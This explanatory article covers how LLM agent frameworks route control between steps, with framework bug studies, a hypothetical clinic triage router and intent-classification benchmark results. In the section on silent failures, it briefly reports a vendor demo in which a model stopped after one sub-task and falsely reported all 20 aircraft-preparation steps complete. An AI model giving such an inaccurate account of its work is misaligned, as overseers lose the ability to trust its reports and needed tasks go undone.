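# Verifying control flow and routing in LLM agent frameworks

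## How does an agent framework decide what happens next?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. The same input can produce different output on different runs, because the program usually draws each next word at random from a set of likely ones. By itself, a model can draft a reply to a customer, but it cannot look up the order or issue a refund. Developers add these abilities by providing tools, which are ordinary functions, such as a database query or a payment call, each with a short description included in the model's input. When the model's output names a tool and supplies arguments, the surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input.

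An agent is a model with instructions and a set of tools, run in a loop until some condition ends the work. *OpenAI Agents SDK* (Willison, 2025) describes the agents in OpenAI's library as little more than that. An agent framework is the software library that runs the loop and stores the state, which is the record of messages, tool results and intermediate values that each step can read and change.

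In the simplest design, one model reads everything that has happened so far and picks the next action. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that 42 work this way. If the job is to change some code and then run the tests, that order is stated only in the text the model reads, and no mechanism stops the model from running the tests first.

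A workflow graph takes that ordering out of the text. Developers write the steps as nodes and the permitted transitions as edges. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach for Building Production-Grade Conversational Agents with Workflow Graphs*, give the usual definition, in which a graph is a pair (V, E) of a set of nodes V and a set of directed edges E. Each node v has a routine that returns an output and a successor node, which must be one that v has an edge to. A run of the agent is a walk from an entry node to a final node. The edges limit where control can go, but the definition doesn't specify how a routine chooses among its possible successors.

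The router is the component that picks what happens next, and each path it can select is a branch. Some products also use "router" for a component that chooses which language model will answer a prompt, typically sending easy prompts to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Choosing the wrong model wastes money or lowers quality, but the workflow still proceeds to the same step. The wrong branch changes what the system does, for example by making it issue a refund by mistake or never call a person.

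### Code conditions on state

The most readable router is an `if` statement. In LangGraph, a widely used open-source graph library, a conditional edge is a function that the library calls after a node finishes. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, the function receives the current state and by default returns the name of the next node, or a list of names if several nodes should run in parallel.

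*Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a database assistant in which a Python function chooses the next step. A model writes a query, a validator checks it, and the function, `route_after_validation`, reads two fields. If the error field is empty, the query runs. If there is an error and attempts remain, control returns to the model with the error message. Otherwise the run fails. Anyone who reads Python can list every case, and the same state always leads to the same branch.

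The framework around such a function can still surprise developers. LangGraph checks the graph's structure when it compiles it, for example for orphaned nodes, but it relies on the developer to specify where a conditional edge can lead. According to LangChain's *add_conditional_edges*, the graph is drawn as if the edge could lead to any node unless the routing function has a type annotation or the developer supplies an explicit map of destinations. A node can also bypass conditional edges by returning a `Command`, an object that both updates the state and names the next node. Fixed edges from that node still run, so both paths may execute if a developer mixes the two. The default cap of 10,007 rounds of execution per run bounds a runaway loop, but a loop that calls a paid model every round could get expensive long before reaching it.

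Microsoft Agent Framework has a similar mechanism. Microsoft's *Edges* describes both plain conditional edges and a switch-case group, in which the framework tries the cases in order, stops at the first match, and sends anything unmatched to a default branch.

### Keywords and regular expressions

A pattern-based router matches text against keywords, stored phrases or regular expressions, which are compact descriptions of text patterns (`refund(s|ed)?` matches "refund", "refunds" and "refunded"). The rule is as readable as any other code, but its input is free text whose wording nobody controls.

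Developers fairly often route agents by matching a set word or phrase in model output, which can misroute them when a model words its message differently than expected. Two samples in Microsoft's guide to group chats, where several agents share one conversation, show this problem. In one, a selector gives the turn to the Writer agent once the Researcher agent's last message contains "i have finished", and otherwise leaves it with the Researcher, so a Researcher that writes "my research is complete" keeps the turn. The other ends the chat when the reviewer's message contains "approve", ignoring case, so "I can't approve this yet" and "disapprove" also end it. These are teaching samples, and a careful developer would tighten them. The standard example in AutoGen, an earlier Microsoft framework, ends when the planning agent writes "TERMINATE", with a limit of 25 messages in case it never does.

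### Embedding similarity and trained classifiers

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings tend to get nearby vectors. To build a router from one, a developer writes a few example phrases for each branch and stores their vectors. When a message arrives, the router computes its vector x and compares it with each stored vector e by cosine similarity:

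cos(x, e) = (x · e) / (‖x‖ ‖e‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The router takes the branch with the closest phrase if the similarity reaches a threshold τ. Otherwise it abstains and sends the case to the default branch or a person. Raising τ produces more abstentions and may reduce the number of wrong branches taken. A reader can inspect the phrases and the threshold, but the scores come from the embedding model, and no written rule explains why one message scores 0.81 against a phrase and a near-paraphrase scores 0.74.

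A trained classifier uses labelled data instead of the handful of phrases. Developers collect past messages, label each with its correct branch, and fit a model that outputs a probability for every branch. The router picks the most probable branch, or abstains if that probability is too low. In practice, the labels largely serve as the specification, so if two clerks labelled the same kind of complaint differently, the classifier learns some blend of the two.

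Neither method needs special support from a framework. A LangGraph routing function is ordinary code, so it can call an embedding model or a classifier before it returns a node name. The graph handles that name the same way as one chosen by an `if` statement.

### Language models as routers

A learned router uses an embedding model, a trained classifier or a language model to choose the next step. The language model is the hardest of the three to interpret but the easiest to set up, because a developer only has to describe the branches in words. It returns its choice to the framework as a label, a tool call or a handoff.

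In Microsoft's email sample, a model reads each incoming email and returns a structured record with a reason and a decision, which must be "NotSpam", "Spam" or "Uncertain". Ordinary code uses the decision to choose the next step, with manual review as the default branch. The steps that receive the email check the decision again and raise an error if it is the wrong one. The model's instructions for choosing between "Spam" and "Uncertain" amount to "Be less confident in your assessments."

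The dispatching code is also worth checking. In an earlier two-way version of the Python sample, both edge conditions return false when the model's reply fails to parse, so the email goes to neither handler and the run ends. The default branch in the later version would not help with this fault, because parsing happens in the step before the switch.

A tool call can select the next node, just as a label can. Park and colleagues describe a shopping agent that the Korean company Kakao deployed in its messenger. Every conversation enters at a general chat node, where the model chooses whether to suggest a tool call that leads to a specialised node or carry on chatting. Splitting the instructions across nodes improved the model's choices. On a test set of 2,100 turns, the share with the right tool and suitable arguments rose from 0.622 to 0.711 for the open model Gemma 3 and from 0.864 to 0.888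 for GPT-4o.

A handoff transfers control from one agent to another. The OpenAI Agents SDK presents each handoff to the model as a tool. OpenAI's *Handoffs* gives the example of a refund agent, whose tool is called `transfer_to_refund_agent`. The receiving agent gets the whole conversation so far unless the developer filters it. Each handoff also has an `is_enabled` setting, which can be a function that returns true or false at run time. This setting is a natural place for a guard, a condition in ordinary code that must be true before a transition is allowed. For example, a developer could disable the refund handoff until the code has confirmed the customer's identity.

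How long a wrong handoff lasts depends on which agent owns the conversation afterwards. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts a handoff, where the specialist takes over, with calling the specialist as a tool, where a manager agent stays responsible for the reply and so can discard a useless answer. In Docker's *Handoff Tool*, the specialist owns the rest of the session. By contrast, Salesforce's *Agent Script Flow of Control* says that, in the version documented in December 2025, every new customer message starts again at a topic called `start_agent`, so a wrong choice there can be corrected at the next message.

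In group chats, the router picks the next speaker. Microsoft's *Selector Group Chat* describes how AutoGen does this. A model reads the conversation and each agent's name and description, then returns the name of the agent to go next. The developer's description of an agent is therefore part of the routing rule. A custom function can override the model, but if it returns nothing, the model chooses. Microsoft advises developers to consider such a function when they are writing several conditions per agent into the prompt.

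*Group Chat and Speaker Selection*, a third-party course page, reports that Microsoft put AutoGen into maintenance mode in February 2026 and merged it into Microsoft Agent Framework. In the new framework, a fixed rotation, a selection function, or an orchestrator agent can still choose the next speaker, though these options have new names.

Other frameworks combine the same methods. According to Wei, CrewAI assigns tasks down a hierarchy of agents that developers define by role. The 2025 releases of Google's Agent Development Kit let developers fix sequences, loops and parallel runs in code, and also let a model pass control to another agent through a transfer call.

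### Readable rules over unreadable values

Most real systems mix these methods, and the mixture can look more transparent than it is. In Agent Script, the model chooses a topic at `start_agent`. The platform then works through that topic's instructions from top to bottom and sends the model the finished prompt. In Salesforce's example, code looks up a delivery date, checks whether the parcel is late, and adds an instruction to apologise only if it is. This fixed sequence runs only for the customers the model has sent to that topic.

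Pearson and colleagues describe a policy assistant with the same structure. When asked whether a company may dismiss an employee at once for expense fraud, it drafts an answer, scores the risk, and pauses for a human reviewer if `risk_level` is high. The routing function is plain code that determines what happens to a question marked "high", but if a language model sets `risk_level`, the function doesn't determine which questions get that mark. Wei classes LangGraph's conditional edges as LLM-driven in general, which is too broad because an edge that only counts retries involves no model. It is useful to trace each value in a condition back to whatever set it.

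### A clinic's message desk

A hypothetical clinic receives 1,000 written messages a day from patients, 20 of them urgent. Its workflow graph has four branches. One triggers an immediate call from a nurse, one handles prescription renewals, one handles appointments, and the default branch sends the message to a human clerk. A router that never chose the nurse branch would be right about urgency for 980 of the 1,000 messages but would miss all 20 urgent ones.

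A pattern-based router for this desk fits in a few lines:

```
URGENT  = r"chest pain|can't breathe|overdose|bleeding"
RENEWAL = r"refill|renew|prescription"
BOOKING = r"appointment|book|reschedule|cancel"

def route(state):
    text = state["message"].lower()
    if re.search(URGENT, text):  return "nurse"
    if re.search(RENEWAL, text): return "renewal"
    if re.search(BOOKING, text): return "appointment"
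    return "clerk"
```

A message that mentions both bleeding and a prescription goes to the nurse because of the order of the checks. Anyone who reads the code can work out which branch any message will take.

| Message | Branch the clinic wants | Branch the code selects |
|---|---|---|
| "I have chest pain and my arm feels numb." | nurse | nurse |
| "Please renew my inhaler. I've used it every hour since last night and it isn't helping." | nurse | renewal |
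| "No chest pain since the new tablets. Can I book my check-up?" | appointment | nurse |
| "I can’t breathe", from a phone that types curly apostrophes | nurse | clerk |

The inhaler and check-up messages are both misroutes, though the check-up error is much less serious. A misroute is the selection of a branch that the specification does not allow for that input and state. The last row is less clear-cut because a person will eventually read the message. Whether the clerk's queue is acceptable depends on how fast it moves and what the clinic has written down.

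The language-model version has two parts. A first step gives the model the message along with an instruction: choose "nurse" if the patient may need care today, "renewal" or "appointment" for routine requests of those kinds, "clerk" for anything else, and reply with that one word. The step stores the reply in the state. A routing function then reads it:

```
BRANCHES = {"nurse", "renewal", "appointment", "clerk"}

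def route(state):
    label = state["label"]   # written by the model
    return label if label in BRANCHES else "clerk"
```

This function is shorter than the other one and easier to check. It can select only the four branches, and a garbled label falls through to the clerk. The table's last column, however, has no counterpart here. A current model would probably send the inhaler message to the nurse despite the apostrophe, but nobody can establish that by reading the instruction. Somebody has to run the messages through the model, perhaps several times each, and measure how often it routes them correctly.

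Verification, in the strict sense, means showing by proof or exhaustive check that a system meets a written specification in every case the specification covers. An example is proving that every message reaches one of the four branches. Testing means running the system on chosen cases, such as a few hundred old messages, and comparing what it does with what it should do. Certification means that an authorized body, normally independent of the developers, examines the evidence and formally accepts the system for a stated use.

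## How do routing failures differ from faults in ordinary software?

When the clinic's pattern-based router sends the inhaler message to the renewals branch, the code runs as written, but the pattern is a poor rule for finding urgent patients. If the language-model version sends the same message to renewals, the code also runs as written, and there is no pattern to correct. In a third case, the model outputs "nurse" and a bug in the framework runs the renewals step anyway. The patient waits in all three cases, but each needs a different repair.

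Software engineers distinguish a fault, a defect in code or configuration, from a failure, which is observable incorrect behaviour. Zhang, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks*, sort the problems of agent systems into three levels. A framework-level bug is a defect in the library's source code. An application-level bug is a developer's misuse of the library or a mistake in their own logic built on it. In a task-level failure, the agent misses its objective even though the code works as intended, for instance because the model made something up. The clinic's weak pattern is an application-level bug, and a bad choice by its model is a task-level failure.

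### Bugs in framework code

Zhang and colleagues studied only bugs in the frameworks themselves. They collected closed bug reports from the public repositories of LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents, a Hugging Face library whose agents act mainly by writing and running code. They kept a report only if the framework's developers had marked it as completed and linked it to a code change. This gave 820 candidates as of 11 August 2025, 419 of them from LangChain. To stop LangChain from dominating the sample, they randomly selected 100 of its reports, leaving 501 in total. They then removed duplicates, reports that covered several bugs, and fixes that changed only test code or peripheral tools. The remaining 409 bugs included 146 from AutoGen and 17 from LangGraph.

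Two of the authors independently labelled each bug's symptom, root cause, location and triggering conditions. They worked in 11 batches and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement rate p_o for the rate p_e that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The score was 0.68 in the first round, 0.96 in the second and above 0.89 after that. The two raters discussed their disagreements after every batch, so an outsider applying the same definitions might agree with them less.

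Four of their counts bear on control flow.

| Label | What it covers | Bugs out of 409 |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected execution sequence (symptom) | Steps run in the wrong order, stop early, carry on too long or omit a tool call | 20 |
| Wrong control flow (root cause) | An ordinary coding mistake, such as evaluating the wrong branch | 23 |
| Orchestration fault (root cause) | Faulty coordination of agents, including routing, speaker selection and stopping | 16 |
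| Orchestration layer (location) | Any bug in the code for agents, tasks, graphs, planning and termination | 82 |

Adding these figures together would count some bugs more than once, because every bug has a symptom, a cause and a location. For example, 12 of the 20 unexpected sequences came from the orchestration layer.

Most of the 409 bugs are conventional. General programming mistakes, most often a failure to handle a particular case, caused 212 of them (52%), and 222 (54%) showed up as a crash or an error message. Even in the orchestration layer, only 32 of the 82 bugs had a cause specific to agents. The other 50 had causes that can occur in any library, such as coding mistakes and incompatible dependencies.

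Developers included tests with 54 of the 82 orchestration fixes (66%), but with only 47 of the 101 fixes (47%) in the layer that handles models and their output. Much of this gap is probably because a test of graph code can supply a fixed state and check for a fixed next step, while a test of the model layer has to simulate an outside service. The figures show only whether a fix came with a test, not how thorough the test was.

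Many of these bugs aren't specific to one framework. Zhang and colleagues looked for 35 of them in the other four frameworks, favouring bugs in features that the frameworks share. They found 16 in at least one other framework, either as the same bug or as a close variant. They did not look at AutoGen's successor, Microsoft Agent Framework.

### A loop that never started and a wrong word in a prompt

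AutoGen-6710 is a bug in GraphFlow, AutoGen's component for workflow graphs. GraphFlow's manager counts each agent's outstanding incoming edges, and an agent becomes ready when its count reaches zero. ZenWayne (2025), who fixed the bug in *add activation group for workflow with multiple cycles*, explains that loops broke this because the manager also counted the edge that comes back from the end of a loop when control first reached an agent inside it.

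In a simplified version, a planner passes work to a writer, the writer passes a draft to a reviewer, and the reviewer can send it back to the writer. The writer has two incoming edges, so its counter starts at 2 and drops to 1 when the planner finishes. The counter can't reach 0 until the reviewer finishes, and the reviewer can't start until the writer finishes. No agent is ready, so the manager selects none.

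According to Microsoft's *GraphFlow (Workflows)*, a run is complete when no nodes are left to execute. The deadlock therefore looked like a normal finish. In June 2025, the project merged a fix that keeps separate counts for edges inside and outside a loop and adds tests for graphs with several loops. The language model did not contribute to this fault, and a developer could reproduce it with dummy agents that return fixed text.

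In SmolAgents-606, a manager agent delegates work by calling its team members as if they were tools. The manager's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input, listed `request` as the only allowed argument, but the function behind the call required `task`. When a model followed the prompt, the function could not accept its call and delegation failed. The fix changed `request` to `task` in the prompt.

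### Why the bug counts give no misrouting rate

Unexpected sequences account for 20 of the 409 bugs, or about 5%, but that share is not a failure rate. The sample excludes task-level failures by design, so a model picking the wrong branch in working code isn't counted. It also contains only bugs that somebody noticed, reported and fixed, and Zhang and colleagues name silent and unreported failures as a gap. Nobody knows how many times the frameworks ran while people were finding these bugs.

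Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of projects in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*. They used keyword filters and then GPT-4.1 to find 13,602 closed issues and merged code changes that appeared to concern bugs in 40 Python repositories of frameworks, libraries, tools and applications. They read a random sample of 385, drawn proportionally from the four kinds of project, and derived 34 fault types from it. Only 37 of the 385 came from applications, so the sample includes little of the logic that individual developers write.

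The category closest to routing is "agent lifecycle and state", with 38 faults in which agents skipped tasks, repeated them, lost track of their state or failed to stop. In one CrewAI case, a defect in the delegation code kept the manager's coworkers from running. The most common root causes in the whole sample were again familiar: mismatched data formats between components (101 faults) and changes in outside software packages (79). The printed category counts add up to 370 rather than 385, so small differences between categories mean little.

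Shah and colleagues then asked 145 developers to rate how relevant each fault type was to their own work. The average rating was 3.97 out of 5, and 122 of the developers said the taxonomy broadly covered the faults they had encountered. Developers also described problems it was missing: model output that is valid in form but wrong in substance, messages that one agent misreads and passes on, workflows that get stuck waiting for human approval, and agents that keep calling services after finishing the task. Several of these are control-flow failures. A taxonomy built from bug reports and merged fixes would tend to miss some of them, because when a model makes a bad choice, there is often no defective line of code to patch.

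To see those failures, researchers have to read the runs. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this for multi-agent systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Six experts read 150 traces, which are full logs of single runs, averaging more than 15,000 lines each. From these they derived MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes. Three annotators then labelled 15 traces in batches of five, revised the definitions after each batch, and reached an agreement of 0.88 (kappa). Human annotators reached 0.79 on two systems that were not used to build the taxonomy.

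The full dataset of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks was too large to label by hand, so OpenAI's o1 model labelled it. On the traces that people had also labelled, o1 matched them 94% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.77. Most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two annotators who usually answer "absent" will often agree by chance, about 74% of the time here by the formula above. The model also missed 23% of the failures that people had marked.

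In the latest version of the study, unnecessary repetition of completed steps accounts for 15.7% of the failures, not recognising when to stop for 12.4%, and stopping too early for 6.2%. Another 13.2% are mismatches between an agent's stated reasoning and its actions. The shares of all 14 modes sum to 100%, so they are proportions of the labels, not of the runs. About a third of the labels therefore concern repeating or stopping, but the share of runs with these failures may differ. Older figures are still quoted, for example in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which uses shares from an earlier version based on just over 200 traces.

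MAST has no category for misroutes. Sending a ticket to the wrong agent might count as a derailed task, a disobeyed role or a mismatch between reasoning and action, depending on the trace. Most of the traces also come from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current models may repeat fewer steps.

One of the study's experiments used ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents have job titles. The agent playing chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion without the chief executive agent's agreement. Changing the workflow to give the chief executive the final say contributed to a 9.4% rise in task success with the same underlying model. The workflow, which should not have let the product officer end discussions alone, was therefore partly responsible for what looked like poor judgement by the model.

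None of the three collections gives a misrouting rate. Measuring one requires running routers on messages whose correct branch is known. The collections do show that many agent failures are ordinary bugs, so any claim that routing failures are a new kind of problem needs to be checked against what conventional software already does.

### When there is no written rule

A misroute is a departure from a specification, but many routers have no specification. Many conventional programs also go into use with vague requirements, and their developers later argue over whether some behaviour is a bug or a feature.

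Even without a specification, though, people can read a conventional program's code to see what it will do. Suppose two nurses at the clinic disagree about whether "my tablets make me dizzy" is urgent. With the pattern-based router, they can read the three patterns and see that the message will go to the clerk. They may still disagree about where it should go, but they can change the pattern and predict the effect on other messages.

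The language-model router gives them no such starting point, because its instructions don't determine where a message will go, and a sentence added for one message may change the result for others. Neither the intended rule nor the actual one can be read, which seems to be a real difference from an `if` statement. However, conventional products that use trained classifiers, such as spam filters, have had the same problem for decades.

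### When nothing reports an error

The claim that agents fail silently while ordinary software crashes is much weaker. In 14 of the 409 framework bugs, the software silently ignored a setting. One LangChain user asked for four GPUs and found that all the work was running on the CPU. In a separate classification by cause, 10 of the 409 bugs came from code that failed to pass an optional parameter on to the function that needed it, a mistake that rarely produces an error message. Some of these 10 may be among the 14.

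An AutoGen bug report by droideronline describes an even more misleading case. If a user interrupts a GraphFlow workflow while control is passing from one agent to the next, the saved state lists no agent as ready. When the user resumes the workflow, it stops immediately and reports "Digraph execution is complete", although agents still have work to do.

A language model can produce the same false report. Cognizant's *Building & Debugging a Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes a demonstration that coordinates the 20 steps of preparing an aircraft for its next flight. In the first design, the top-level agent handed the whole procedure to one other agent and waited for the result. The model frequently stopped after the first successful sub-task and reported that all 20 steps were done. This is the vendor's own account, and it gives no counts. In AutoGen, an engineer can interrupt the workflow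 at the same point, inspect the saved state and correct the code that wrote it. In Cognizant's system, a model generated the false report as text, and no single line of code produced it. Cognizant changed the design so that the top-level agent runs the 20 steps itself and can check whether each one has happened.

Agent failures can also produce obvious errors. In *Hierarchical Process*, a thread on CrewAI's user forum, a manager agent's every attempt to delegate failed with an error that the coworker did not exist. Another thread there, *Manager agent delegates task to wrong agent in a hierarchical process*, describes a problem that is harder to notice. A system with one agent for technical support and one for billing sent a ticket about a modem with no lights on to the billing agent. The answer began "Not a billing issue" and then gave reasonable advice about the power outlet and the cord.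 The customer would have had little reason to complain, but the user who posted the output had noticed the routing mistake.

The cause of the modem misroute is uncertain. A reply in the same thread suggests that the user set up the manager incorrectly by giving it a task of its own, which would make this an application-level bug. The model may also have made a poor routing choice. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for a single failure because causes can interact, and assigning several labels may be the best option here.

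Routing failures and ordinary software faults can both be silent, but a wrong choice between valid branches also passes every check of form. The clinic's test that a label is one of four permitted words accepts "renewal" for the worsening asthma patient as readily as for a routine refill. Conventional software can also produce valid but wrong values, such as a tax bill calculated at last year's rate, but someone can look up the current rate and recompute the bill. To catch the asthma misroute, somebody has to read the message and judge it.

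Frameworks can also make a failure harder to notice. In *Error calling custom tool*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a SmolAgents user quotes an error in which a call to a team member failed because of an unexpected argument. Part of the message, "You should only ask this team member with a correct request," is meant for the calling agent, which can try again, do the work itself or give up. In ordinary software, a developer decides in advance what happens after an exception, but here a model may decide, and the developer may see only a slower run or a less complete answer.

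### When the fault is in prose

In SmolAgents-606, a text file of instructions gave the wrong name for a function's `task` parameter. Compilers don't check such text, but the same is often true of database queries and web templates in conventional programs, which compilers treat as strings. Because the names in the prompt and the code must match exactly, a short script could compare them and catch this kind of mistake.

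SmolAgents-1097 would be harder to catch with a script. The framework wrote an agent's plan into the conversation as a message from the model, and some models then kept planning instead of starting the task. The fix added a user message saying "Execute the plan," which got the agent to move on without any change to the plan or the code that ran the steps. The earlier version had no type or signature error, and it failed only with some models.

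Ordinary libraries also use prose differently, to inform developers rather than to instruct a model. Zhang and colleagues attribute 51 of the 409 bugs to documentation, most often to incorrect examples. A mistake in a manual may lead a developer to write bad code, though the developer may notice it first, whereas a mistake in a tool description goes directly to the model on every run. Anyone who edits that description to make it read better also changes the routing rule, possibly without knowing it.

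### When the failure vanishes on a second run

Conventional software has long had intermittent faults, often caused by race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The 409 framework bugs include six concurrency faults. In AutoGen-4490, the code did not wait for one save to finish before moving on, so saves could finish out of order. A bug like this may appear once in a hundred runs and stop appearing when an engineer tries to investigate it.

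Still, a race has a definite cause. Once engineers know which ordering is harmful, a test can force that ordering every time, and a correct fix prevents it permanently. When a model samples its output at random, a misroute may just be an unlikely sample. Suppose a router sends a particular message down the wrong branch on 5% of runs, independently each time. An engineer who reruns it ten times will see ten correct results with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and may well close the report as impossible to reproduce. Better instructions might lower the 5%, but a few correct runs can't show that the rate is now zero. If an outside company hosts the model, the rate could also change without the developer editing anything.

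These bug collections don't show how common such failures are. Shah and colleagues filtered out irreproducible reports as noise, and Zhang and colleagues required a completed fix, which is hard to write for a failure that nobody can reproduce. Both choices make sense for a study of bugs, but they exclude many of the cases that matter most for learned routers.

Developers can classify their own routing failures more easily if they save the state and the model's raw reply at every routing step. After a misroute, they can run the routing function on the saved reply without calling the model again. If the model wrote "nurse" and the function returns the renewals branch, the fault is in ordinary code and will appear on every replay. If the saved reply was already "renewal", the function worked correctly, and the cause is the model or something in its input.

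## How accurate and how stable are pattern-based and learned routers?

The clinic's keyword rule for urgency matches four phrases. "The chest pain has gone, I need my refill" contains one of them, so the rule sends it to the nurse even though the patient only wants a renewal. A patient who writes "My chest feels tight since the new pills" may need care today, but the message goes to the clerk because it contains none of the phrases. Adding "tight" to the rule would catch that message, but it would also send the nurse "Money is tight, is there a cheaper inhaler?"

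False alarms and misses need separate measures. For the nurse branch, let TP be the number of urgent messages that reach the nurse, FP the number of other messages that reach the nurse, and FN the number of urgent messages that go elsewhere:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over all branches, so a rare branch counts as much as a common one.

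*A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (2026) compares hand-written patterns with language models on intent detection, which means identifying what kind of request a message makes. Explanation requests made up 44% of the real questions. Every message the patterns labelled as an explanation request was one (100% precision), but they found only 9% of the explanation requests because they recognised only textbook phrasings, such as an imperative verb with an explicit cue.

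Most of this weakness did not show up on invented questions. On the synthetic set, the patterns had a macro-F1 of 65.6 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had 60.2, a difference that could be due to chance. On the real set, the patterns scored 62.5 and Gemini 80.6. The patterns failed to detect any intent 9 times on the synthetic set and 133 times on the real one. People who invent test messages probably imagine much the same phrasings as people who write patterns. However, one of the other two language models tested did worse than the patterns on the real set, scoring 53.8.

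### Boundaries that nobody chose

The clinic's three patterns overlap, and the routing function stops at the first match. "I need an appointment to talk about my prescription" matches both the renewal and booking patterns, and it goes to renewals because the function checks for renewals before bookings. The clinic deliberately put the urgent check first, but it may never have considered the order of the other two. Patterns can also match by accident. "I read on Facebook that my tablets were recalled" goes to appointments because "Facebook" contains "book".

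An embedding router also has a boundary between renewals and appointments, where a message is equally similar to the nearest example phrase from each branch. A developer who adds a phrase to the appointments branch moves that boundary, which sends some messages to appointments that used to go to renewals. The developer doesn't see which ones.

Some routers give each branch its own threshold and use priority to choose among the branches that clear theirs. *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this goes wrong in Semantic Router, a rule language for sending prompts to different language models. In the paper's example, a question about quantum tunnelling scores 0.52 for mathematics and 0.89 for science. Both scores clear a threshold of 0.5, and the mathematics rule has the higher priority, so the question goes to the mathematics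 model and the compiler gives no warning.

For embedding routers, geometry shows when such a conflict is possible. A cosine similarity above τ means that the angle between two vectors is smaller than arccos τ, so the messages that clear a branch's threshold fill a circular cap on a sphere around that branch's central vector. Two caps overlap when the angle between their centres is smaller than

arccos τ₁ + arccos τ₂

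With both thresholds at 0.8, each cap extends about 36.9° (arccos 0.8) from its centre, so the caps overlap whenever the centres are less than 73.7° apart, or have a similarity above 0.28. Branches for renewals and for side effects of medicines could easily be that close. A message could then clear both thresholds, but a developer needs real messages to find out how often one does. For trained classifiers, Liu and colleagues argue that no check of the rules alone can find these conflicts, because whether they occur depends on which messages arrive.

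For embedding routers, they propose rescaling the scores in a group to sum to 1 and requiring the winner to exceed a threshold. They state that any threshold above 1/k leaves at most one winner among k branches, but this holds only when the rescaling is extremely sharp. Otherwise, two of three branches could each score 0.45 and both exceed one third. A threshold of 0.5 guarantees at most one winner, but it still leaves a boundary where two branches score equally, and that boundary was also not deliberately chosen.

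### Messages that fit no branch

Patients will also write about things the clinic's router has no branch for, such as a parking fine. These messages are out of scope, and a good router abstains on them.

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the test now known as CLINC150. Crowd workers wrote 22,500 short requests covering 150 intents, such as transferring money or changing the language setting, and the researchers added 1,200 requests that fit none of them. BERT, a neural network that the researchers trained further on their own data, was the most accurate classifier on in-scope requests, at 96.9%, but it recognised only 40.3% of the out-of-scope ones. Applying a confidence threshold raised the second figure to 52.3%. The most any system recognised was 66% of out-of-scope requests, which required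 250 out-of-scope training examples instead of 100.

In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) repeated the test with newer systems. They trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the full training set, and a simple classifier on word frequencies. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, only the list of intents, with no examples.

| Router | In-scope requests correct | Out-of-scope requests recognised | Overall accuracy |
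|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 90.7% | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| RoBERTa | 96.0% | 58.1% | 89.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.2% | 85.6% | 88.5% |

RoBERTa and Haiku are statistically tied on overall accuracy, but they make different mistakes. The published recall and F1 scores allow a rough breakdown of their errors on the 5,500 test requests:

| Error | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
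| In-scope request sent to the wrong intent | about 170 | about 330 |
| In-scope request rejected as out of scope | about 10 | about 160 |
| Out-of-scope request sent to some intent | 419 | 144 |

Rejecting a request usually takes some of a person's time, while a wrong intent starts the wrong action. On this test set, Haiku would start about 470 wrong actions and RoBERTa about 590. That ranking depends on the share of out-of-scope requests, which is 18% in the test set. By the same arithmetic, RoBERTa would start fewer wrong actions than Haiku if the share were below about 11%, as it may well be at a clinic with a clearly labelled message form.

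Rodrigues and Vas also tested a router that compares embeddings, much like the one a developer builds from a few phrases. It scored 64.2% overall on CLINC150 with five examples per intent and 75.1% with all the training data. Both figures come from one small embedding model. A better model might do well on four clearly distinct branches, but five phrases would still only loosely define each branch.

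On ATIS, an older set of flight enquiries with plentiful training data, RoBERTa scored 95.9%, the word-frequency classifier 95.2% and Haiku 84.1%. Haiku scored lower partly because ATIS uses compound labels such as "flight+airfare", and Haiku often combined labels in plausible ways that weren't on the list. But when RoBERTa was trained on one half of CLINC150's intents, it scored 0% on the other half, because it can only output labels from its training. Haiku scored 93.9% on the new half after receiving the new list. A clinic that adds a vaccination branch would have to retrain a classifier, but with an LLM router it could add one line to the prompt instead.

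### The clinic's confusion matrix

A confusion matrix counts messages by the branch they should take and the branch they did take. Suppose Router A never chooses the nurse branch and produces these counts on one day's 1,000 messages:

| Correct branch | Sent to nurse | Sent to renewal | Sent to appointment | Sent to clerk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 20 |
| renewal | 0 | 410 | 0 | 0 | 410 |
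| appointment | 0 | 0 | 350 | 0 | 350 |
| clerk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 220 | 220 |

Router A's correct decisions lie on the diagonal and add up to 980, so it is 98% accurate even though it misses every urgent message. A clerk may notice seven of the 20 patients in time, but the other 13 are in queues for routine requests.

Router B sends 18 of the 20 urgent messages to the nurse, along with 60 that are not urgent. It makes 62 errors, so its accuracy is 93.8%. Its recall for the nurse branch is 90% and its precision is 18/78, or 23%. The clinic would probably prefer it, even though the nurse would make 60 unneeded calls a day.

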